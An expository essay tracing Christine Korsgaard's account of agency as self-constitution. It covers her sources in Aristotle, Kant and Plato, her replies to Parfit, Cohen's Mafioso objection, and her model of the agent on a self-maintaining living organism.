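# Korsgaard on self-constitution: rational agency modelled on the living organism

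## The claim and the older ideas it uses

Self-constitution is the central idea in the moral philosophy of Christine Korsgaard, an American Kant scholar who taught for many years at Harvard. It means making oneself a single agent, and remaining one, by acting on one's own principles. Korsgaard worked towards the idea in papers from the late 1980s onwards and set it out in full in *Self-Constitution* (2009). In November 2024 she returned to the theory behind it in a Frankfurt lecture, *Constitutivism and the Value of an Action*.

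Korsgaard holds that a human being becomes a single agent by acting, and has to go on acting to stay one. Most people assume instead that the agent exists first, with her wants and beliefs, and then acts. On Korsgaard's view, a human being has a body, a history and plenty of impulses before she does anything on a given morning, but these don't yet make her a single agent.

When a man who has sworn off cigarettes lights one at a party, his friends may ask whether he lit it or the craving did. Korsgaard takes the question literally. A movement is his action only if it comes from him working as a unit. If it comes from some force at work in him, it is closer to something that happens to him. He works as a unit to the extent that he acts on principles he would also stand by tomorrow or at the next party, and this unity does not exist before he acts. An action can therefore fail, whatever its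 results, by failing to unify the person who performs it. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, quotes Korsgaard's moral conclusion that what makes actions good or bad is "how well they constitute you".

Explaining action as self-constitution can sound self-absorbed. If someone asks a woman why she gives to famine relief, the natural answer is that people are starving, and "it is part of my self-constitution" would be strange to say. Chappell suggests on Korsgaard's behalf that the first answer gives the content of the action and the second its form, and that the two need not compete.

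Self-constitution also raises a puzzle about timing. If a person's first action creates her self, later actions contribute nothing to creating it. If a whole series of actions creates it, nobody can tell how well any one of them constituted her until the series is over. Chappell responds by reading self-constitution as self-maintenance as much as self-creation, an activity that lasts as long as the person does. Children learn to read gradually, with no exact moment at which they first can, and the ability to act on principle can develop in the same way. There need not, then, be a first principled action that comes from nowhere.

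Korsgaard models rational agency on the living organism. Living things maintain themselves. A giraffe keeps itself a giraffe by living a giraffe's life, and a person keeps herself an agent by acting. When a person governs herself by a law she gives herself, which philosophers call self-legislation and Kant called autonomy, is she doing at a higher level what an animal does when it feeds and heals, or do the two only sound alike? And does the account apply to artificial agents, which may bring their policies (standing rules for what to do in a class of situations) into some kind of unity?

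Korsgaard uses Aristotle to explain how an agent can be the author of a movement. An author must be unified, and she explains this unity using Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. She takes from Kant the principles that are supposed to unify the agent.

### Aristotle on axes and animals

Aristotle analyses a thing into its matter, the stuff it consists of, and its form, the arrangement of that stuff that lets the thing do what things of its kind do. The iron and wood of an axe could serve as a doorstop and a curtain rail. They make up an axe because somebody has put them together so that they can chop, which is the axe's function, or characteristic activity. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that if an axe were a natural body, its soul would be the power to cut, and without that power it would be an axe in name only. Likewise, he says, an eye that has lost its sight is no more a real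 eye than the eye of a statue.

Two consequences of this are important for Korsgaard. First, a thing's kind sets a standard for it. A blunt axe is bad as an axe, however anyone feels about axes. A norm that applies to a thing simply because of its kind is a constitutive standard. Second, the standard determines whether something is an axe at all, as well as how good an axe it is. An axe that keeps getting worse at chopping eventually stops being an axe. Aristotle's remark covers only the total loss of that ability. Korsgaard also needs to cover partial loss, because people who act badly are usually still acting.

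In *Aristotle's Function Argument*, Korsgaard (2008) defends a reading on which a thing's function is how it does what it does. Treating "function" as "purpose" does little harm in the case of an axe, but it would be a serious mistake for a person or a giraffe, since neither was made for a purpose. Human beings do things by making rational choices. Calling this the human function describes how human beings operate and leaves open whether they have a purpose.

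Living things are a special case of form. In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), a lecture on duties to animals, Korsgaard summarizes Aristotle's view. A car is matter arranged to travel fast under human guidance, while a living thing is matter arranged to maintain and reproduce its own arrangement. It constantly uses up its fragile materials and replaces them through nutrition, and it reproduces by imposing the same arrangement on new matter. It acts as if its purpose were simply to go on being what it is. Here, "self-maintenance" means an activity by which a thing preserves the arrangement that makes that activity possible.

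An axe has nothing like this loop. It can hang on a wall for a century and still be an axe, because its form does not depend on its use. Aristotle thought that a form is a standing capacity, which a creature keeps while asleep, much as a scholar still knows grammar while thinking about something else. But a creature keeps its capacities only because some of them stay active. On his account, the nutritive power tends to keep whatever has it as it was, food helps it do so, and an animal deprived of food ceases to exist.

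In *On the Soul*, Aristotle discusses the view of some of his predecessors that fire causes growth in plants and animals, since fire too seems to feed itself and grow. He objects that a fire grows without limit as long as it has fuel, while an organism grows to a certain size and in certain proportions. Spreading or lasting is therefore not enough for self-maintenance. The activity must also keep some definite form, and anyone who says that a person, or anything else, maintains itself should be able to say what that form is.

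The other detail, Aristotle's explicit claim that no substance generates itself, fits Korsgaard's account less well. He says a substance's parents generate it, and it only maintains itself. Korsgaard uses "constitution" to cover both making and maintaining oneself, and on this evidence Aristotle's biology supports only the maintaining.

### Kant on organisms, and why he did not build freedom on them

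Kant comes nearer to the idea of self-making in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), where he says provisionally that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces other trees of the same kind. It also produces itself as an individual by growing, because it turns foreign matter into its own material before adding it, and Kant insists that this growth is a sort of generation. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but it dies if they are repeatedly stripped off. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. A watch also cannot produce other watches or repair itself, and its maker is outside it. Kant therefore requires two things of a natural purpose. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another and thereby the whole. A watch meets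 the first requirement, but only an organism meets the second.

Kant's idea of a self-organising being looks like a model for a self-governing person, and Khurana's *Life and Autonomy* sets out the parallel in detail. A self-organising being brings about the order it is under, rather than receiving its principle from a designer, and it can fall short of that order, as a sick animal does. An autonomous will, likewise, is subject only to a law of its own. It is surprising, then, that Kant never uses the organism to explain autonomy, a point Khurana also makes. For Kant, the will is free exactly to the extent that the agent's living nature does not determine it.

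One of Kant's reasons for this is that he thought it irrelevant to freedom whether the cause of a movement lies inside or outside the thing that moves. A clock drives its own hands but is not free. He held that morality requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin something without any earlier event fixing what one will do, and he never attributed that power to plants or animals. Another reason is his argument in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that if nature's only purpose for us were survival and happiness, giving us reason would have been a poor choice, because instinct would have served that purpose more safely. In the same book he denies that moral laws rest on human nature, and holds that the command not to lie applies to every rational being, human or not.

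In the third *Critique*, Kant treats the concept of a purpose as a guide for investigating organisms, and does not claim to know that they really are purposes. He says that we apply the concept by a distant analogy with our own capacity to act for ends. He therefore uses practical reason, which we know from the inside, to make some sense of organisms. Korsgaard goes in the other direction and uses organisms to make sense of practical reason. She is entitled to do so, but she cannot rely on Kant's authority for it and needs her own arguments for the organism model. Khurana allows that a philosopher who gives up transcendental freedom as a condition of practical freedom can go back to the parallel, and reads Hegel as having done so.

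### The two imperatives

Korsgaard takes two principles from Kant. One is the hypothetical imperative, which requires you to take the means to your ends. A woman who wants to pass her driving test in May but can't park should practise parking. The requirement lapses if she drops the plan, but as long as she keeps it and never practises, she is failing by a standard that comes with her own plan.

The categorical imperative applies whatever your plans are. It requires you to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "do this act for the sake of that end". Kant gives the case of a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to repay it, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to. His maxim is to make a false promise for the sake of getting the money. If everyone in need acted on that maxim,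 lenders would stop believing such promises, and a false promise would no longer get anyone money. So he can't will his maxim as a universal law and still count on it to work for him.

Korsgaard's boldest claim is that both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative follow from the idea of acting. As Garnett reports the argument in *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, to act is to constitute yourself as the cause of some end. To be the *cause* of the end, you must take some suitable means to it, which gives the hypothetical imperative. For *you* to be the cause, rather than a passing impulse, you must act as one thing, which is supposed to give the categorical imperative. The step about means is fairly easy to accept. The step about unity matters far more to the argument, and Garnett finds the notion of unity behind it problematic. Even if an agent has to be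 unified, it doesn't follow that she can be unified only by acting on principles that everyone could will.

### Constitutivism and the regress of "why should I?"

People try to derive morality from the idea of action because of a difficulty in justifying norms. Suppose the borrower did promise, and now asks why he should pay. The lender replies that he promised. The borrower asks why he should keep promises, and the lender says that people rely on them. The borrower then asks why he should care about that. Each answer brings in another norm, and he can ask the same question about the new one. The lender can go on answering for ever, declare that some norm simply binds everybody, or appeal to something the borrower wants, such as a good name. But the borrower may not want it, or may think he can get away with not paying this time.

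Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind agents because conforming to them is part of being an agent. If that is right, questions about why an agent should follow a norm can end at a point that isn't arbitrary. A man building a house can't sensibly ask why it should keep out the rain, since he is already trying to build something that does. He can give up building, but Korsgaard thinks nobody can give up acting, so the standards of action hold for everyone who can ask about them. Other philosophers, including David Velleman, defend constitutivism with different accounts of what action involves.

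Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, describes the aim of Kantian ethics as a morality that follows from the conditions of action and therefore applies to all agents, whatever their circumstances, interests or concerns. Fyfe says such a morality would follow if the argument for it could be made to work.

In a 2019 paper, Korsgaard distinguishes two versions of the idea, and the difference shows why she needed more than Aristotle. The constitution requirement is that a thing must meet a standard to some extent to be of its kind at all, as an axe must. The self-constitution requirement is stronger: the thing must make itself into a thing of its kind by conforming to the standard. An axe does not make itself an axe, so nobody blames it for being blunt. Korsgaard finds some grounds in Aristotle's ethics for saying that his virtues meet the constitution requirement, but she argues that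 they do not meet the stronger one, and that this leaves him unable to explain moral responsibility.

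## 1989–1999: practical identity and the unity of the person

In the late 1980s, before she argued that agents make themselves, Korsgaard asked the narrower question of why a human being should regard herself as one person at all. Her answer already tied this unity to action.

### One body and one life

Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) is a reply to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's existence consists only in the existence of a brain and a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or further entity. As Anomaly explains in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (2008), Parfit thought that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention. He imagined a machine that scans a traveller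 and builds an exact copy of her elsewhere out of new matter. If the machine leaves the original alive, both survivors have these links to the woman who stepped in, although they can't both be her. The number of links can also vary. A woman of thirty may have few links to the seventy-year-old she will become, and Parfit held that she can then reasonably care less about how that older woman fares.

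Korsgaard accepts Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument but denies that it settles anything practical. She begins by asking what makes someone one person at a single moment. Someone reading an article, for example, is also sitting in a chair, tapping her foot and feeling thirsty, and she has ambitions and vices.

Part of the answer is that she has only one body to act with. Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves joining the two halves of a patient's brain, and in experiments each half can then work without any sign of knowing what the other is doing. One such patient shoved his wife with one hand and tried to hug her with the other. If the halves kept sending contradictory orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done, so they have to reach some agreement. In daily life these patients mostly manage to act as one. When one half turns the neck to look at something, the other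 feels the tug and looks too.

The rest of the answer concerns how a choice looks to the person making it. Someone deciding whether to resign looks for reasons rather than waiting to see which desire wins, even if the strongest one always does. To look for reasons, she needs some principle for choosing that she regards as her own. In this sense, Korsgaard says, she is a law to herself.

None of this yet connects Monday's agent with Tuesday's. Korsgaard admits that one lasting body could house a series of agents, each unified for its own moment. She argues against this picture in three steps:

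1. Any action takes the agent some way into the future, and careers and friendships take her years into it.
2. To choose even now, she must identify with something that gives her reasons, and what she identifies with usually extends ahead of her, as a plan of life does.
3. So she has to identify with her future in order to be the agent she is at present, and the idea of an agent who exists only now has no clear content.

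Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Most of us suppose the reverse, that we lead one life because we are one person.

Anomaly objects that projects and friendships take time but seldom a lifetime, and that some rewarding projects last only a few weeks. Korsgaard's argument would then show only that people with projects need some continuity, which Parfit can accept. Anomaly also thinks Korsgaard misreads Parfit when she accuses him of deriving claims about what we should do from facts about identity. Parfit assumes from the start that people have reason to promote their own good, and uses facts about identity to adjust how far that reason extends.

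The objection about length seems right. On Korsgaard's argument, someone who drifts from one five-year enthusiasm to the next would be one agent for about five years at a time. A plan of life would join the enthusiasms together, but not everyone has one. The objection does not defeat the weaker claim that how far a person is one agent depends on what she is trying to do, and Korsgaard later built on that claim.

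Parfit had likened persons to nations, which are nothing more than their citizens living together on a territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison, and she would use it again. People with a shared history become a state only when they adopt a way of settling conflicts and making decisions. A state is something a nation can make of itself, not a hidden entity underneath it, and a human being can likewise make a person of herself.

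Authorship matters for the same reason. A coward who takes a drug to become brave can change a great deal and still be the same person, but if a surgeon makes the same change without consulting her, the continuity that matters to her is broken. The 1989 paper therefore includes some self-making, but it doesn't model this on an organism. The body only supplies the need for unity. In a note, Korsgaard describes growing up as the human animal being beaten and shaped into a person, who then has to fit the animal's needs back into a human life. Here the animal is a problem for the person's unity, and nothing in the description suggests that animals have a unity worth copying.

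### Reasons and practical identity

Korsgaard (1992) turned from unity to obligation in *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures at Cambridge. She asked what gives moral claims their authority over someone for whom doing the right thing will mean a great sacrifice. An expanded book followed in 1996.

Korsgaard's argument begins with self-consciousness. Other animals, she says, attend to the world, and their desires move them. A human being can also attend to the desire itself, and once she does, it no longer simply moves her. This gap between feeling an impulse and acting on it is reflective distance. The person must now decide whether the desire is a reason to act, and calling it a reason means saying that it has survived her scrutiny. But she can also scrutinise anything she offers to support it, so the regress of "why should I?" arises in her own thinking.

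Korsgaard uses an argument from Kant to stop the regress in which each reason for acting needs a further reason. A free will needs a law, because choosing for no reason isn't choosing, but the law can't come from outside, or the will wouldn't be free. So the will must give itself a law, and the only condition is that it have the form of a law, which is what the categorical imperative requires.

Korsgaard departs from Kant here, because the argument so far doesn't establish how widely the law must range, and so doesn't require anyone to adopt the moral law. A person who treats every passing desire as a reason has a law of a sort, and an egoist has one that covers the interests of her whole life. The moral law is the special case that covers all rational beings. Under this law, a person may adopt a maxim only if she and every other rational being could agree to follow it together.

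The range depends on how the agent thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this her practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your actions worth doing. Most people have a jumble of these identities. A woman may be a psychiatrist, a Catholic and a friend. Each identity gives her reasons to act and obliges her not to do what it rules out. A colleague who tells her that a psychiatrist doesn't gossip about her patients hardly needs to say "ought". If she violates an identity that is fundamental to her, she can no longer see her life as worth living, which Korsgaard calls being "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead".

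People can shed most of these identities, though. The psychiatrist can retire and the Catholic can lose her faith. To get from here to morality, Korsgaard argues as follows:

1. Without some practical identity a person would have no reasons, and being reflective, she could not then act.
2. She needs such an identity because of the kind of animal she is, a human one.
3. Once she sees this, she can ask whether it matters that animals of this kind live up to their identities.
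4. If she answers no, her particular identities lose their hold on her as well.
5. So if she is to act at all, she must value her own humanity.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion concerns only the agent's own humanity. Korsgaard concedes that consistency can require me to accept that your humanity gives you reasons, but not that it gives me any. To fill the gap, she models an argument on Wittgenstein's case against a private language and claims that reasons, like meanings, are shared. In her example, you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. You can't dismiss that thought because he is not you, since to hear his words as words you must already recognise him as someone. The egoist answers that this merely describes how susceptible people are to one another. He has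 a point, since a torturer can understand every word of a plea and carry on. Korsgaard would say that the torturer is ignoring a reason he has, but that he has one is what the egoist asked her to show.

### A living thing as a law to itself

Near the end of the last lecture, Korsgaard discusses the pain of other animals, which seems to matter. This is a difficulty for a theory that bases all value on humanity. She responds with Aristotle's account of living things, whose "self-maintaining form" she describes here as an identity that they preserve. A hungry animal has a reason to eat, namely that it will die if it doesn't. The animal perceives this reason without knowing that it has it, and its revolt against the hunger makes the hunger painful.

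Korsgaard then compares the person with the organism. Human beings by nature construct a practical identity, much as living things maintain a physical one, and each is a law to itself. A person who sees on reflection that some way of acting threatens her identity must reject it, and this is obligation. Pain is the animal's counterpart, in which it perceives a threat to its identity and must reject it. She concludes that "life is a form of morality", or, less strangely, that morality is the form human life takes.

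The 1992 lectures therefore already contain much of the later organism model: the self-maintaining form, the identity that needs preserving, and the idea that a norm can come from what a thing must do to remain itself. But Korsgaard uses the parallel there to explain why pain seems to give us reasons and why we have obligations to animals, not to explain what an action is.

The parallel is also inexact in two ways. First, the animal preserves an identity it already has, while the person constructs hers. Second, it is unclear in what sense the animal is a law to itself. Earlier in the same lecture, Korsgaard says that an animal's desires are its will, and in a note she classes animals with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called wantons, creatures with no view about which of their desires should move them. If an animal simply does what it wants, "a law to itself" can't mean the same thing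 for an animal as it does for a person.

### Cohen's Mafioso

An animal that stops eating dies, but a person who betrays a friend will probably live on. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, attacked her comparison between wrongdoing and loss of identity on this point. In a passage that Downing quotes on a philosophy blog, Cohen imagines giving nothing to distant people who are dying, and thinking "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". He believes he has done wrong, yet he feels entirely himself. If anything, a sudden fit of philanthropy would make him lose his sense of who he is.

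Cohen's best-known objection is about a Mafioso who sees no point in keeping promises just because they are promises, or in relieving suffering just because it is suffering. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because he couldn't live with himself otherwise. Everything Korsgaard says about practical identity seems to be true of him, so either he is obliged to do the hideous thing or practical identity isn't what makes an obligation binding.

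In her reply, published in the 1996 book, Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso is in a sense obliged. But she thinks he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he kept reflecting, he would find that being a Mafioso matters to him only because he is a human being who needs some identity. He would then have to value humanity and give up the role.

This reply rests entirely on the five-step argument about humanity. But Korsgaard says in a note to the lectures that accepting the deeper identity does not cancel the shallower ones, and that the deeper law need not always win. So even a Mafioso who accepted the whole argument might have conflicting obligations from the two identities. More generally, O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that Korsgaard cannot justify the critical resources people use to find their way among their practical identities, and that self-legislation is therefore arbitrary.

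The Mafioso example shows that an identity can have almost any content. If content can't separate good willing from bad, the natural next place to look is the form of willing, and Korsgaard's work moved in that direction. It is hard to know how much of this was due to Cohen, because some of the ideas were already in the lectures he was criticising. Korsgaard said there that "integrity" means oneness, and that living up to their own standards is what makes someone one person.

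She had also located the goodness of a maxim in its form, using an example from Plato about a weapon. It is fine for me to keep my own weapon because I want it, but wrong to keep yours because I want it. It is right, however, to keep yours if you have gone mad and may hurt someone. The second maxim has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third, so its wrongness must come from how its act and purpose fit together. These were supporting points in 1992, but her argument relied on them more after Cohen's objection.

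### The city and the soul

Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, returns to the question of what makes a movement somebody's action. She starts with what she calls the Combat Model, in which reason and passion fight for control of a person and virtue consists in reason's winning. Hume found this picture everywhere in philosophy and ordinary talk. He denied that reason and passion fight, because he thought reason isn't a force, but Korsgaard thinks he never properly questioned the picture.

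Suppose a man wants a third drink, judges that he shouldn't have it, and drinks it. On the Combat Model, his thirst was stronger than his reason. But then his drinking is the outcome of a struggle between forces inside him, and it's hard to say how it differs from a blush or a twitch. Had he refused the drink, reason would have been the stronger force, and the refusal would be no more his than the drinking. If we add that the man himself chooses which side to follow, we have to explain who he is, if he is neither his reason nor his passion, and on what principle he chooses. If he chooses reason because it is more reliable, he is already using reason to weigh the merits of each side, and it's hard to explain how he could ever choose the drink.

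Korsgaard's alternative is the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato's *Republic*. Plato's city has rulers who make its laws and policies, auxiliaries who enforce the laws and defend the city, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who provide for its needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit (which shows itself in anger and indignation) and appetite. Korsgaard reads these as offices in a procedure. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. The soul follows this procedure even when its parts don't conflict. When a thirsty woman drinks a glass of water she has no reason to refuse, Plato describes her soul as assenting to her thirst, as if answering a question.

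The difference is clearest with cities. Sparta goes to war if a Spartan soldier attacks an Athenian on the orders of Sparta's rulers, but not if a Spartan attacks one in a brawl. The two attacks may look exactly alike, but the first belongs to the city because it came through the city's constitution. In the same way, an act belongs to the whole person when it comes through her procedure for making decisions, and otherwise it belongs only to something in her. On this model, she should follow reason because she identifies with her constitution, which puts reason in charge. Korsgaard admits that later books of the *Republic* suggest instead that a person should identify with reason itself.

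Korsgaard thinks Plato's definition of justice, each part doing its own work, makes good sense as a rule about offices, though it can sound like one about the division of labour. A president who goes to war without the congressional agreement the constitution requires has taken over somebody else's role, and we call that unjust. These procedures do not get their authority from good results. An acquittal stands even if evidence of guilt turns up the next day. People accept such outcomes because they could not act together without some procedure. Korsgaard finds the same structure in Kant. An inclination proposes an act for the sake of some pleasant end, and the will tests whether it could make that maxim its law.

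If an unjust soul is in a state of civil war, the person can't act, and then nobody ever acts badly. Kant faces the same problem if only autonomous acts are really acts. Korsgaard takes this apparently disastrous consequence as the main reason to accept the two theories, because it shows that their moral standards are constitutive standards of action, and so a bad action is a defective one. She later used the badly governed cities of the *Republic* to explain how a defective action can still be an action.

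Plato's own argument raises a further difficulty. Socrates asks whether a gang of robbers could get anything done if its members were unjust to one another. Thrasymachus, who has been praising injustice, agrees that they couldn't, and Socrates concludes that completely unjust people can't achieve anything. But the robbers need only be just among themselves, and a gang that shares its loot fairly can rob strangers very efficiently. Cohen's Mafioso could be like such a gang, with his reason controlling his appetites in service of the code. To rule him out, Korsgaard needs to show that this kind of order falls short of unity. In her 1992 lectures she had already denied that anyone could have a reason "just now and never again", and she later developed this into an argument that nobody can will an act for one occasion only. On its own, that argument wouldn't rule out the Mafioso, who follows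 his code every time.

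## 2002–2009: the living organism as the model for agency

The Mafioso's soul has a kind of order, so Korsgaard needed to explain what unity is and why an agent has to aim at it. She began in her 2002 Locke Lectures at Oxford, which grew into *Self-Constitution*. A blog post, *Locke Lectures by Christine Korsgaard* (2007), lists the six lecture titles, several of which reappear in the book. The first lecture, "The Metaphysical Foundations of Normativity", became the second chapter, "The Metaphysics of Normativity". The chapter starts with constitutive standards, turns to the nature of life, defends teleology (explaining things by what they are for) and ends with a paradox about making oneself. Korsgaard had used the organism in 1992 to explain why pain matters, and she now used it as her model of what acting is.

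Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A thing such as a house is matter arranged so that it can do something. This arrangement is its form.
2. The form makes the matter one object. Without it there is only a heap.
3. So the form also sets the standard for the object. A house that shelters people badly is a bad house, and something that can't shelter anybody isn't a house at all.
4. A living thing is matter arranged so as to keep up that same arrangement.
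5. So a living thing makes itself into the kind of thing it is, and its standard is to go on doing so.
6. An agent also exists only as long as it keeps itself together, and it does this by acting.
7. So action is self-constitution, and an action is good, as an action, to the extent that it constitutes its agent well.

Most of Korsgaard's material about houses and living things comes from Aristotle. The claim that agents resemble living things in this way is a further premise, because someone could accept everything she says about giraffes and still think that an agent exists whether she acts well or badly.

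### What makes a heap into a house

Suppose a woman building a house asks why she should add a roof. The answer is that without one, the house won't keep anybody dry. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, quotes Korsgaard as saying that asking "why?" again "does not make sense", since sheltering people is what houses do.

If a woman wants to paint her house fluorescent purple, a neighbour may tell her that it will look ugly. She can ask why she should care, and Silverstein agrees that a constitutivist has no special answer. Korsgaard reserves the word "defect" for faults like a leaking roof, which make a house bad at being a house.

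A house can't fix its own leaks. The standard applies to the builder, because she is trying to build a house. Kahn, in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics*, calls this kind of norm internal to the activity. A carpenter who builds a house front for a film and leaves off the roof hasn't built a defective house, because he was never trying to build a house.

Korsgaard says that normative principles in general are "principles of the unification of manifolds, multiplicities", or mere heaps, into objects of particular kinds. For example, a builder may start with a heap of bricks, beams and tiles. Because the house has to keep out the weather, she lays the beams across the walls and the tiles over the beams, overlapping them so that water runs off. The same requirement explains why the assembled materials count as one thing, and a surveyor will check whether the house meets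 it.

On Korsgaard's view, there would be no object to judge without the norm, whereas we usually think of a norm as something applied to an object that already exists. She says the same about people. Someone who fails to act on universal principles is, in a phrase Chappell quotes from the book, "a mere heap, of unrelated impulses". The principles of practical reason are supposed to unify impulses into an agent, as the requirement of shelter unifies bricks into a house. If they do, asking why an agent should follow them is like asking why a house should keep out the rain.

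In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, Garnett explains that houses can be better or worse, and that a defective house stops being a house only at the limit. A house with a leak is still a house, but it stops being one if the beams rot and the roof falls in. Korsgaard says that actions can also be defective by degrees, though Silverstein argues that this still leaves too little room for bad action.

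### The giraffe's product is a giraffe

In the account Chappell quotes from Korsgaard, a giraffe characteristically lives as a giraffe, stays one and produces more giraffes. Its activity mostly produces the giraffe itself, whereas a house serves the people in it and a shoemaker makes shoes for other people.

A giraffe's meal illustrates how an animal maintains itself. A hungry giraffe sees an acacia branch as something to eat. In her 2004 lecture on animals, Korsgaard says that animals maintain themselves partly by forming a picture of their surroundings and using it to find their way around, so looking and walking are as much a part of self-maintenance as digestion is. The giraffe's legs and neck bring its mouth to the branch, its tongue strips off the leaves and its stomach breaks them down. All this depends on how the giraffe's parts fit together, which is its form. The leaves supply material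 for new blood, muscle and stomach lining to replace what has worn out. The new material takes on the old arrangement, so the giraffe keeps its long neck and working stomach and can eat again tomorrow.

The giraffe differs from the house in two ways. First, the house had a builder, who existed before it and could walk away from it. Nobody builds the giraffe. Its parents started it off, but its own organised body now keeps itself organised. Second, the house exists whether or not it is doing anything, while a giraffe that stopped everything it does, including breathing and pumping blood, would be dead. For a giraffe, existing and carrying on these activities are the same process.

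The comparison also supports Korsgaard's claim that agents can't give up acting the way builders can give up building. A giraffe doesn't exist apart from its activity, so it can't drop that activity and take up another. Likewise, an agent would still have to be an agent to turn to something else. The comparison doesn't explain why there should be an agent at all, and critics later pressed Korsgaard on this.

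Korsgaard seems to mean the comparison literally. Kohler (2021) reads her as holding that self-constitution, which Kohler glosses as "perseverance of the self, so to speak", is the constitutive standard for all agency and applies to human beings and other animals in the same way. Rational beings differ in that the purpose of self-constitution is accessible to them. On this reading a giraffe is already an agent, not only an illustration of agency. The reading also helps with a difficulty in the 1992 lectures, where it was unclear how an animal that just does what it wants could be a law to itself. An animal and a person could both be laws to themselves in that each keeps itself in existence, as the kind of thing it is, by its own activity.

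But reproduction, which is part of the giraffe's function, has no obvious counterpart in a person's agency. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in treating it as one of the most characteristic activities of living things. Yet a giraffe can keep itself alive for twenty years without having any young, and when Korsgaard turns to agents she discusses how they hold themselves together rather than how they reproduce. So her model is the individual animal feeding and healing itself, which is narrower than a biologist's description of a giraffe's life. Natural selection and ageing also make it doubtful that an animal is organised to preserve itself, and Korsgaard had to deal with both later.

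### Purposes without a designer

Korsgaard's teleology is fairly mild, as Silverstein says, though many readers will balk at the idea that a giraffe's body is *for* anything. A thing's "internal teleological organization", the way its parts work together in its characteristic activity, settles its function and so what kind of thing it is. It doesn't need a creator or designer to give it a purpose from outside. Her view is therefore compatible with biologists explaining the giraffe's long neck without supposing that anybody meant giraffes to have one.

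Korsgaard's main thought is that we can't see a thing as one object without seeing it as organised for something. When a bicycle leans on a fence, the chain is part of the bicycle, but the fence isn't, even though the handlebar touches it. Nor is the mud on the tyres, however long it has been there. To tell what belongs to the bicycle, you need to know that the wheels, chain and frame work together to carry a rider, and that the mud and the fence don't help. Someone who didn't know what bicycles do could list every piece of metal and rubber in the yard without knowing which pieces made up the bicycle. You don't need to believe that anyone designed the bicycle, since you could identify its parts just as well if you thought the wind had assembled it.

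This seems too strong as a claim about every object. A boulder isn't for anything, yet it is one thing because it moves in one piece when you push it. Korsgaard could reply that a boulder is one thing only in a weak sense, and is closer to a heap than a giraffe is. She could also give up the general claim, since her argument needs it only for houses, animals and agents.

If no designer's intentions settle a thing's function, something else must distinguish that function from the thing's other effects. A heart pumps blood but also makes a thumping noise, and a house shelters a family but also shades the neighbour's tomatoes. Pumping counts as the heart's function because it helps to keep the whole body going, including the heart, and the thumping doesn't. A house doesn't maintain itself in this way. Sheltering people seems to be its function largely because people build houses and live in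 them for that reason, and Silverstein describes a rival view on which the builder's intentions help to fix what a house is for. Korsgaard's defence of teleology therefore works better for organisms than for the houses she starts with, but this does her argument little harm, because she wants to model agents on organisms.

Silverstein presses constitutivists on how they get from what a thing is for to what anyone ought to do. He thinks constitutivism promises to ground ethics in non-normative facts about agency, which it fails to do if claims about function are already normative. If those claims aren't normative, constitutivists face Hume's question of how to derive an "ought" from an "is". Korsgaard accepts what she describes as an ancient thesis, "the identification of the real with the good". On this view, the form that makes something a house is also what makes it a good one, so there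 is no separate step from the facts to the norm.

This seems right for a person building a house, because she can't treat what houses are for as an idle fact. But a zoologist can know what a giraffe's lungs are for without concluding that anybody ought to do anything about them. What a thing is for implies an "ought" only for someone who is making it. So the argument applies to agents only if they are always making themselves, as the builder makes the house.

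### The paradox of self-constitution

It is hard to see how anybody could make herself. If Anna becomes an agent by acting, there is no agent to perform her first action. If she is already an agent, she doesn't need to make herself one. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) quotes Nietzsche's mockery of philosophers who want to pull themselves up by the hair "out of the swamps of nothingness".

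Korsgaard uses the organism to answer what she calls the paradox of self-constitution, that an agent must seemingly already exist in order to make itself. The paradox depends on thinking of the maker and the product as a builder and a house, where the builder has to exist first. Being a giraffe consists in a giraffe's activity, so the giraffe does not have to exist before that activity begins, and "maker" and "product" are two descriptions of one process. In the same way, a person does not exist as an agent before acting. Self-constitution is an "endless activity" that goes on for as long as the person does.

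This also changes what it means to fail. As Garnett explains, Korsgaard thinks that whatever "chooses" irrationality has failed to constitute itself as an agent, and so hasn't chosen anything. Garnett mentions Robert Nozick's joke about an argument so powerful that anyone who rejected its conclusion would die. Korsgaard's argument may look like an attempt at one, but she doesn't think the agent exists first and then suffers the penalty. She softens her view by allowing for degrees, since most people who act badly are agents to some extent.

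The giraffe example resolves only part of the paradox. When a giraffe bites off a leaf on Tuesday, its body is already working as a unit, thanks to what it ate last week. The bite belongs to the giraffe because of that existing unity, and the bite helps to provide the unity the giraffe will have on Friday. This isn't paradoxical, because the two unities exist at different times. But Korsgaard makes a stronger claim about action. In a passage that Chappell quotes, she says that whenever you choose an action "you are constituting yourself as the author of that action". So the choice, unlike the giraffe's bite, is supposed to produce the same unity that makes it yours.

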